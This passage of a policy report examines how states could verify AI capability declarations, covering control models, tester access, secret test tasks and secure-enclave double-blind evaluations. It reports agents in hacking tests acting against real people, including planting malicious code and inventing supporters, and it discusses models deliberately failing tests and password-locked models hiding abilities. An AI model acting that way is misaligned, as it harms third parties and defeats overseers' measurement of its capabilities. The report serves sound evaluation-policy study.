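If a body tests A's models every 180 days, and A needs 30 days to turn a permitted model into a dangerous one, a scheduled test has a one in six chance of falling within those 30 days. With monthly inspections and a breakout time of a year, about twelve inspections would take place before breakout was complete. To get the same warning for AI, the body would need to test far more often or find a way to notice changes between tests.

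Brundage himself offers some replies to this pessimism. He thinks the crisis plausibly would not have happened if the 2015 agreement had still been in place. After the United States left it in 2018, inspectors kept reporting facts, but there was no longer an agreement on what should follow from them. He also notes that almost everyone wants to avoid rogue AI and easy access to biological weapons. A body that audited everyone against a few basic standards could give competitors enough confidence not to abandon all caution.

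Belfield argues, against critics who consider the IAEA a failure, that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. He responds to the objection that software is intangible by saying that training an advanced model takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, which inspectors can find. This is a good answer for locating where companies build models, but it does not help a tester who already has the model find out what it can do.

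Checking a declaration would also require less of the body than Brundage's example does. B wants to know how often the model can complete an attack, and finding that out is more like measuring the amount of enriched uranium than detecting a secret decision to build a bomb. Still, if A's model succeeds in 45% of runs and the danger level is 50%, a few days of extra training might push it over. A and B could agree on a lower warning level, say 30%, above which the body would test every month.

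Brundage hopes that capable and credible AI auditors might cover some of the last mile, because they could watch continuously. B would then have to trust the auditor as well. If the best available auditor came from one of A's companies, B would again be relying on A.

Findings can also make a state less willing to be inspected. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked the next day. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with it. Israel might well have attacked even without the vote. But A could fear that an unfavourable result would give B an excuse for sanctions or an attack, and refuse the test when B most wanted it.

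### Chemists in several countries analyse the same sample

A neutral body could rely partly on testers employed elsewhere. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, argues for building expertise in many places and connecting it. He points out that the internet grew this way, with separate organisations for technical standards and for allocating addresses. He supports mandatory testing and independent evaluation but is less sure about a new global institution. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) combines a central institution with expertise spread across many places.

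The OPCW has its own inspectors and a small laboratory, but for off-site analysis it sends samples to designated laboratories, which are national laboratories it has examined and approved. Many belong to defence ministries or their research agencies, and the United States, Russia and China have all had laboratories on the list. A state might not trust a result that came only from an adversary's laboratory.

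The inspectors collect the sample themselves, divide it, seal the portions and record everyone who handles them. The inspected state can keep a portion for its own analysis. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse samples that leave the site. The OPCW also sends control samples, some clean and some with a chemical added. The laboratories receive coded containers, so they should not know which are controls. If a laboratory misses the added chemical or reports a chemical in a clean sample, the OPCW has reason to doubt its other results.

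Laboratories qualify through proficiency tests, which the OPCW normally holds twice a year. The organisers add relevant chemicals to samples such as soil or water, and the laboratories have 15 days to identify them and report their findings. To join the list for this kind of analysis, a laboratory needs at least two As and a B in three consecutive tests. It must then take part at least once a year and keep up its grades, or the OPCW suspends it. A laboratory fails the test if it reports a chemical that isn't there, so it can't safely report everything it suspects.

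The system was tested publicly in 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain identified a nerve agent and blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and four designated laboratories analysed them. Their results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, though the OPCW did not say who had used it.

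Two days after the OPCW published its summary, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent, in the samples. The OPCW explained that it had put a chemical used to make BZ in a control sample to check the laboratory's work, and that the laboratory had found it. The control worked as intended, but the leaked control result gave Russia a way to cast doubt on the findings.

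### The same model at two institutes

In an AI version, the secretariat of a small international body would organise the tests and national institutes would run them. The first step would be the entrance exam. Twice a year, the secretariat would send each institute control models whose abilities the secretariat already knew. Some would be strong controls, which are models above the agreed danger level that an institute should report as dangerous.

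Suppose an institute tests four strong controls in a year, and the secretariat suspends it if it reports two or more of them as below the danger level. An institute that misses half of all dangerous models, through incompetence or because it deliberately understates the danger, has about a 69% chance of suspension, while one that misses 10% has about a 5% chance. More controls would better distinguish the two institutes, but each control takes weeks of skilled work.

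When A makes a declaration, it lists the versions of its model and the secretariat chooses one. The secretariat records that version's digital fingerprint so it can check that every institute gets the same one. It then picks two approved institutes in other countries, here called C and D. A and B may each strike a few institutes from the approved list beforehand, and neither government's own institute takes part.

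Each institute gets access to three systems under code names: A's model, a strong control and a weak control. The secretariat knows that the strong control can complete the simulated attack in about 70% of runs with good prompting. The institutes use the same scoring rules but find their own prompts, without talking to each other. They send back their results and full logs:

| | Strong control | Weak control | A's model |
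|---|---|---|---|
| Institute in C | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Institute in D | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Without the controls, the results for A's model would look reassuring, since two independent institutes got low scores. But D's institute got only 6 successes in 20 tries from a model that should succeed about 14 times. Chance alone would produce a result that low less than once in 3,000 such tests, so the institute's testers were probably poor at elicitation, and their low score for A's model is weak evidence of what it can do. The secretariat should set that score aside and bring in a third institute.

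The controls would also make it harder for an institute to protect A. An institute that doesn't know which system is A's could protect it only by lowering every score, and a low score on the strong control would reveal this. If one institute reports a much higher score for A's model than the other, the secretariat can replay that institute's logs to check whether the attack worked. If it did, the higher score should count, for the same reasons as in a joint test.

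A second institute adds most when its mistakes differ from the first one's. If each institute misses 20% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4% of them, and two "below" reports would reduce B's doubt from 40% to about 3%. If they use the same software and follow the same guide, they will often miss the same models, and the second report will reduce B's doubt by much less. The secretariat should therefore prefer institutes with different methods, even though their scores would be harder to compare.

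### Where a model is not like a vial

The OPCW knows what a control sample contains because its staff or a partner laboratory prepared it. The secretariat of an AI body could know that a model can complete an attack, because someone has seen it do so. It could never be as sure that a weak control lacks the ability, since a better prompt might bring it out. Controls are therefore better for catching institutes that miss dangers than institutes that invent them. To catch the second kind, the secretariat would have to rely on the logs.

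Good controls would also be hard to disguise. Unlike a coded vial of chemicals, a model may give its maker's name when asked, and experienced testers know the style and speed of the famous ones. If C's staff recognised the controls, they would also know which system was A's. To prevent this, the secretariat might use copies of A's own model as controls, training them to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Researchers have built such "password-locked" models to see how well testers can recover a hidden ability. A would have to hand over a copy of its model or let the secretariat train the controls in A's data centre.

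Chemists also need only a tiny sample of the material they are investigating, which does not let them make more. A copy of a model's parameters, however, is the whole model, so the staff of both institutes would probably have to connect to computers that A controls. A could then read their tasks, or give C one version of the model and D another, unless some technical check prevented it.

The results also differ in kind. A laboratory reports whether a chemical is present and can compare the sample with published reference data, while an institute reports how often a model succeeded after a certain amount of effort. Chemists with better instruments would still find the same nerve agent in the Salisbury sample, but C's score of 5 in 20 would go out of date, as any model score does. The secretariat would therefore have to keep testing models that had already passed.

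OPCW inspectors can go to the site of a suspected chemical attack and choose what to collect, but the secretariat could choose only from the versions on A's list. To find out whether A had left a stronger version off the list, the secretariat would need inspections and outside information of the kind that the IAEA collects about states.

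## Who can give a tester access to a privately owned model?

In April 2026 UK AISI ran a test very like A's simulated attack. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated network, and did so in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute could run this test only because Anthropic gave it access to the model. In September Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, without letting the institute test it first.

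National institutes, joint teams and neutral bodies all need permission to test a privately owned model. A developer that grants it also decides how much of the model the testers may see, which largely determines what they can conclude.

### From the public interface to the weights

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses a three-level scale of access. At the lowest level, a tester can only send requests and read the answers, while at the highest the tester can examine everything inside the model. It helps to split this range into five kinds of access, which a developer can grant separately.

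The most basic form of access is the public interface that ordinary customers use. B's officials may not need A's help to get it. If the public model breaks into the simulated network, they know it can do so, but they learn much less if it fails. Suppose the model succeeds in 40% of the runs it attempts, but its safeguards make it refuse three-quarters of the time. In 20 runs, B's officials would typically see 15 refusals and 2 successes, a score of 10%. They could leave out the refusals, but the remaining five runs are too few for a reliable estimate.

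The owner takes little extra risk at this level, since the public can already use the model. A competitor could still train a copy on the model's answers, and Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium even here. They cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to copy OpenAI's models in this way.

A developer can also give testers a version with reduced safeguards. It may offer a "helpful-only" model, which follows requests that the public version would refuse, or switch off the separate programs that block dangerous requests. The score then reflects the model's ability much better, though testers still can't tell whether better prompts would raise the score or whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

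The danger for the owner is that someone steals a tester's password and gets access to a capable model without safeguards. Testers can also cause harm by accident. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It had run the test 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its hacking safeguards disabled, took the other two.

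*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes a UK AISI test in which an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented people to argue for accepting it. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic accepted that its model's behaviour had contributed, and paused some outside hacking tests. An accident during one tester's work can therefore lead a developer to suspend other testers' access.

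Seeing the model's reasoning helps testers interpret failures. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but a developer may show customers only a summary. With the full text, B's testers might see that the model lacked the knowledge to attack a certain program, or that a wrong filename stopped it. They might even see that it failed deliberately because it had recognized the test. They couldn't rule out deliberate failure just because the text didn't mention it, since a model's written reasoning may omit things that influenced its answer. The owner's main worry is again that a rival could train its own model on this text.

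Fine-tuning means training the model further on chosen examples, which changes its parameters. If the model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs with good prompts, but in 7 of 10 after a few days of training on solved networks, B learns how capable an attacker with the same access could make it. Fine-tuning may also bring out an ability that a model is hiding, but the testers can't always tell whether the model already had the ability or learned it during the fine-tuning.

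Hurel and colleagues consider the right to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access for its owner, because a malicious tester could remove safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. A developer can reduce the risk by letting testers train an isolated copy, then deleting it.

Finally, the developer can hand over the model's weights (its parameters). B's testers could then run the model on their own computers for as long as they liked, without the developer watching, and be sure that nobody had swapped in a different model. They still couldn't prove that no better prompt exists or that A has no stronger model. The developer would also permanently lose control of the model. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

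To check A's figure of 2 in 10, B should ask for reduced safeguards, the model's full reasoning and supervised fine-tuning, all on the developer's computers. B would rarely need to take the weights away.

### What have developers agreed to share?

UK AISI has had some of this access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the institute began trying in May 2025 to get past the company's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI provided helpful-only models and unreleased versions of its safeguards. It also switched off some protections and the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers could read the reasoning of the programs that monitor for misuse, which is separate from the reasoning of the model being monitored.

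The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI acknowledges that the institute found failures that would have been much harder to find without this access. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

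CAISI's work with OpenAI shows why testers also need time. In July 2025 the American centre examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws but at first thought that an attacker couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, it found a way to combine them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If CAISI had had to report after its initial analysis, it would have wrongly said that the flaws couldn't be exploited.

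OpenAI wanted these flaws found because it could fix them and sell a safer product. It would have less reason to help if the result went into a declaration that might lead to limits on its models.

The American agreements do not oblige a developer to help either. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum that set out how the US institute would receive major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are more specific. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that they support testing in classified settings and let evaluators from across the government take part. These agreements are also voluntary, though developers may provide models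 with reduced or removed safeguards. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

UK AISI also relies on voluntary arrangements. A further weakness is that Britain is not home to any major AI developer (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*), so nearly every leading model the institute wants to test belongs to a foreign company.

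It is also hard to find out which models the institute has received. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on such tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If UK AISI published nothing about a model, B couldn't tell whether the institute had been refused access or had found something alarming.

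### What if the tester has the wrong passport?

Even a developer willing to give a tester access needs its government's consent. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-US nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later. The government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

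Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the directive, which also covered foreigners inside the United States. A joint test in an American data centre would therefore not have solved the problem. A neutral body could perhaps have sent only its American staff, but B would then have had to rely on Americans to judge an American model.

The restrictions lasted 18 days, long enough to ruin a two-week test that had taken months to arrange. They were also hard to predict. Later that month OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Yet OpenAI was expanding its partnerships with organisations in Australia, Japan, Poland and several other countries while Anthropic was barred from serving foreigners. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's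 Mythos-like model* (2026) found no clear reason for the difference, so foreign testers could not have predicted from a model's score whether they would get access.

While the models were unavailable, Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, published a review of Anthropic's system card, the technical report that comes with a model. Simula had set out to examine only the documents. Anyone can do this kind of review without permission, and it may reveal that a developer left out an important test, but it would give B no new measurement.

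For a joint or neutral test, A would need to exempt named testers from such restrictions in advance, for a particular model and period. A could still withdraw the exemption, so the agreement should require it to tell B promptly if it stops a test and to hand over the results so far.

### Why did Britain not get Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Lucy Fisher and Madhumita Murgia then reported in the Financial Times that UK AISI had not been able to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organisations had. They said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. TNW relayed the report without independently verifying it, but UK AISI's director soon acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee.

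Ticong explains that the two new models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 is generally available but blocks some hacking and biology work that vetted researchers can do with Mythos 5.1. Testing Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer would therefore not have made up for the missing access.

Anthropic had not publicly explained its refusal when the story broke. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, UK AISI wrote that the company had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic also said it was working to expand access. The restriction to American organisations doesn't fully explain the refusal. Ticong notes that UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations.

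A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted time to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg.

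LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents this request as the cause of the refusal. Mint writes only that Anthropic "appears" to have followed it, which fits the evidence better. OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but this doesn't rule out such a request, because American officials may have finished with Astra first.

The White House reversed its policy in October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. He announced on 12 October that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that he did not list them all, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident that access would continue, but said a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

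TNW suggested that withholding one model might be an isolated decision, and the October reversal gives that view some support. It also quoted Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who expected more refusals because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Both views could be right, since the Americans restored access within weeks, but only after a close ally had asked repeatedly. Narayan also credited a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland. A rival state or a new international body would probably have less influence.

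Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute has "no teeth" if it depends on companies to volunteer their models, and that governments should make testing mandatory.

### Can the law force a developer to open its model?

The European Union has partly done this. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, a category that includes Claude and GPT. The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to check a company's compliance when its documents don't provide enough information. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

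If B, the receiving state, is a large market, it can require A's companies to submit their models for testing as a condition of selling there, without waiting for A to invite it. The Commission's power to do this is meant to enforce European law, not to check declarations between states, but other governments could copy the method.

The AI Act works less well for the most sensitive models. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, doubts whether the Act covers a model that its developer does not offer in the EU, and points to an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer's strongest internal model, which B would most like to examine, could therefore be out of reach. The Commission might have a stronger claim to access the model underlying Mythos 5.1 if Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe.

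European law also can't cancel an American export control. If the Commission demanded access to a model that Washington had forbidden foreigners to use, the developer would have to break either European or American rules. It would probably obey its own government and either pay the fine or leave the European market.

European officials have also had to negotiate for access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but it did not get access to Mythos 5.1, according to TNW. ENISA does not hold the Commission's powers under the AI Act, so its talks did not show whether those powers work.

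A law that gives testers a right of access must also define how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to internal parts of the model and to versions without safeguards. But Hurel and colleagues note that nobody agrees on what counts as sufficient. A developer could offer two weeks with the public version and claim to have complied.

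### How could a developer let outsiders in safely?

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper to make access to a model less of an all-or-nothing choice. They consulted 39 experts, including some from leading AI companies, and matched each kind of access with its risks and precautions. The risk ratings are expert judgements, which they describe as indicative. Google supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators and independent researchers, but not government regulators or open-weight models. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access.

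Many of the precautions are standard in computer security. Testers get only the access their task requires, through accounts that expire automatically. The developer records each session and keeps the weights where nobody can export them, for instance in a secure enclave. Contracts require testers to delete their data afterwards.

Some of these precautions would cause trouble between rival states. If the developer screens testers for security, A could use the screening to exclude B's most skilled people. Session records protect the model but show the developer which tasks the testers used. Hurel and colleagues also propose that testers tell the developer about a dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours. This is sensible when the developer needs to fix a flaw, but it would give the developer time to lobby A's government before B heard the result. A and B could require the testers to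 notify both governments and the developer at the same time.

An evaluator embedded in a company could see stronger versions of a model that the company has not released and notice when further training has made an old result obsolete, while a visitor who tests one chosen model would miss both. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators, whether or not its competitors did the same. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

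But these pledges are voluntary, and B would need to know who selects the evaluators, who pays them and whether they may speak to a foreign government. If Anthropic chose an American firm and bound it to secrecy, B would gain almost nothing. Even one evaluator might be very useful to B if B had helped to choose them and they could confirm that A had declared its strongest model. A permanent presence is riskier for the company than a short visit, because someone with months of access can gather information that no single session would reveal.

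### Models that anyone can test

Testers don't need the developer to give them access to an open-weight model. The US centre assesses Chinese models this way, including several from DeepSeek in September 2025, and UK AISI published a comparison in July 2026 that covered open-weight models. Testers who download the weights can remove safeguards, fine-tune the model and repeat a test whenever they like, without revealing their tasks or results to the developer.

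A declaration about an open-weight model is therefore the easiest kind to check. If A reports 2 successes in 10 runs, B can run the same test a hundred times itself, provided it has enough computing power to run the model. But B would usually still lack the full training data and the developer's internal test results.

The exception also helps the United States more than China. American officials can examine many leading Chinese models without asking Beijing, because Chinese companies often publish their weights. Chinese officials can't do the same with Claude or GPT. China might reasonably ask for access to closed American models in return for a declaration about its own, or tell its companies to stop publishing weights. A's published models may also not include its best one.

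### Which arrangement gets the best access?

For closed models, A's own institute is best placed to get access. The US centre already has agreements with the five main American developers and can work in classified settings, and the nationality rule of June 2026 would not have excluded it. Developers can still refuse it, but it is backed by the government that controls their exports. This advantage applies only when an institute tests its own country's models. UK AISI, one of the most experienced testers in the world, still lost access to an American model.

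Joint testing comes second if A and B are allies. The American and British institutes have both tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so developers have accepted this arrangement before. The developer has to admit one more government, and A's institute can vouch for the visitors. A can still withdraw its consent quickly, as the British experience in September shows.

If A and B are allies, a neutral body would have the most difficulty getting access. It has no agreements with developers and no government of its own to lobby for it, and its staff would come from many countries, so a developer would have more people to screen. If A and B are rivals, a neutral body should have a better chance than a joint team, because A and its developer would probably rather admit a Swiss or Brazilian tester than one who works for B. Neither would get much access at present, since an American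 company has little reason to open its best model to Chinese officials or to an organisation that answers partly to China.

A treaty could change this order. If A's law required developers to admit the neutral body's testers, specified how much access the testers must have and exempted them from nationality rules, the body would have a firmer right to test A's models than the US centre has today.

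## How can a model be tested when the test questions or the model itself are secret?

A treaty might get B's testers into A's data centre, but they would have to enter their tasks into A's computers, where A could copy them. B could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but only if A's developer handed over the weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights just to keep a benchmark secret. Usually, therefore, either B has to expose its tasks or A has to expose the model's weights.

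### Why would anyone keep a test secret?

Some tests contain dangerous knowledge. To find out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, testers need an answer key, and a good answer key describes how to make one. A simulated network for hacking tests is fairly harmless if it is built from common products, but if it copies a real power company's network, it also shows how to break into that network. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that methods for eliciting dangerous capabilities could also help people misuse current or future models.

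A can also learn about B from B's tasks. If B's biology test concentrates on two pathogens, A can guess that those two worry B. If one of B's simulated networks contains an unpublished flaw in a common firewall, A learns that B knows about the flaw. A can then repair its own firewalls or attack other people's. Test results are sensitive too, and Thurnherr thinks leaked ones could point a rival towards research it hadn't considered promising.

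A test also loses its value once a developer has trained on it. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that this contamination inflates scores more in larger models (both cited by Trask and colleagues). A could also use leaked tasks to lower its score, as it could after a joint test.

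Developers can agree by contract not to log a tester's prompts. But B couldn't check whether A's developer had complied, and even an honest developer might add the prompts to its training data by accident.

### The American hacking tests are classified

In November 2024 the American institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members included the Department of Defense (including the National Security Agency), the Department of Energy (including ten of its national laboratories), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members planned to write benchmarks and test models together in fields such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking and conventional military capabilities.

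This improves the tests, because a nuclear laboratory knows which steps in building a bomb are hard. But the laboratory can't show a foreign government a test based on that knowledge. The institute set up the taskforce just before the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network, so it was building these tests while preparing to share its methods with partners.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

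Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government must protect their intellectual property and limit what it discloses. The order does not authorise a licensing requirement for new models. It allows officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not provide for sharing them with other governments.

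Suppose the United States, as A, tells B that its leading model is below the NSA's threshold. B doesn't know what the tasks were, where the threshold is or how close the model came to it. If the tasks were unusually hard, a dangerous model could have failed them all without anyone cheating.

The earlier formula shows roughly how much this secrecy could add to B's doubt. Suppose an unseen test makes B raise its estimate of honest misses from 10% to 30%. If B already suspects A's institute of protecting A, its doubt after a "below" report is 30% instead of 26%. If B trusts the institute completely, its doubt is about 17% instead of 6.6%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a secret test reduces an ally's confidence more than a rival's, because the rival had less confidence to begin with.

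A could let B inspect a sample of the tasks. Before the test, A would give B the digital fingerprints of a hundred tasks, so that A couldn't replace any later. Afterwards, B would pick ten at random for A to reveal. If A had sabotaged twenty of the hundred, for instance with wrong filenames, B would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. A would then have to retire the ten revealed tasks. This could work for many hacking tasks, but A could hardly reveal even one answer key for a nerve agent.

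### What would allies show each other?

Thurnherr asked what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the Network. She weighed the benefits of sharing, such as trust and consensus, against the harm a leak could do to national security or a company. The table gives her tentative answers and adds what B could learn about a declaration from each kind of information.

| Advice | Information | What B would learn |
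|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation and risk standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute | How A's institute is supposed to test |
| Decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods, results for released models, early research, forecasts of risks and capabilities | How hard the testers tried, and whether B's own results agree |
| Withhold from the Network | Results for unreleased models, access to those models, weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at developers | What A's strongest models can do |

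The institutes might still share the information in the last row with a few trusted allies. Thurnherr worries that companies would stop cooperating with an institute that passed on too much, which is a serious risk when companies provide their models voluntarily.

Unfortunately, B needs the information in the last row most. If a developer never releases its strongest model, the results will stay in that row. Thurnherr was writing about a group of friendly governments, so a rival could expect less.

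Evaluators from rival countries already meet, under stricter rules. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, describes a group that NTI set up with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Its participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that test what AI can do in biology. They may discuss only public information, and only in general terms. They may not share exact prompts, unpublished benchmark content or ways of getting round safeguards.

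The group plans to write a common reporting template but will not test or certify models. It also plans to give all its participants the same finding and ask what they would do about it. This would show whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to accept. A and B could use such an exercise to agree on what "2 in 10" means, but it wouldn't help B check whether the figure was right.

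### Two secrets in one sealed computer

With a secure enclave, B could run its secret tasks on A's secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Computer scientists explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each types a balance into a sealed computer, which shows who has more and then erases both numbers. Both millionaires need to be sure that the computer is running only that program and that nobody can look inside.

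An enclave relies on its chip to sign messages and to keep data secret. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave is running, the chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops. If the computer's owner removes the memory, they will find only encrypted data.

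As the enclave starts, it takes a digital fingerprint of each layer of software, from the start-up code to the test program. It then signs all the fingerprints in a report called an attestation. B can compare these fingerprints with those of the software it has approved. Ideally the software is public and anyone can rebuild an exact copy. Otherwise B can confirm that the enclave is running a fixed program but can't tell what that program does.

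Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that A and B could follow like this:

1. A and B agree on the test, and one of them starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side asks for an attestation and checks it.
3. If necessary, each side provides a mock version of its secret material, so that the other can write code that works with it.
4. A uploads the model and the code that runs it, while B uploads the tasks and the code for the test. All of this travels over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
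5. Each side reads the other's code, and nothing runs until both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever A and B agreed should have it.
7. The enclave shuts down and erases what it held.

The code may also contain trade secrets, so each side can hide parts of it as long as a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions can do calculations but can't send data out of the enclave.

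The approved list protects B's tasks from theft, but it doesn't guarantee a fair test. A could make a strong model perform badly by adding random noise to its calculations, and the list might not prevent this because adding noise is also just arithmetic. B would need evidence that A's ordinary service runs the same hidden code.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this kind of work, tried the method in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used public material instead of real secrets. GPT-2, a model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential data. The test ran on an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip, in Microsoft's cloud.

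Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the partners spent the rest writing, checking and approving. The outside researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which did no harm with GPT-2 but would worry the owner of a commercial model.

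On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that Google had designed for speed and low cost. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) nevertheless describes it as "frontier class".

Two organisations tested it. AVERI, an American research institute that works on checking AI systems, used prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. AVERI decrypted the model's answers to these prompts, and its staff marked them. Singapore's national institute used its own secret prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms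 that the testers could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no scores, so the pilot's main result is that the procedure worked. A foreign government's institute tested an American company's closed model without showing the company its questions. For B, that is a more useful precedent than the 2024 pilot, though all the published accounts come from organisations that took part.

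Trask and colleagues also admit important gaps. Google could not easily run the model using only open-source components, so the testers could not inspect all of the code or check all of it against an approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild exact copies of the enclave's operating system, because Google builds it with private keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

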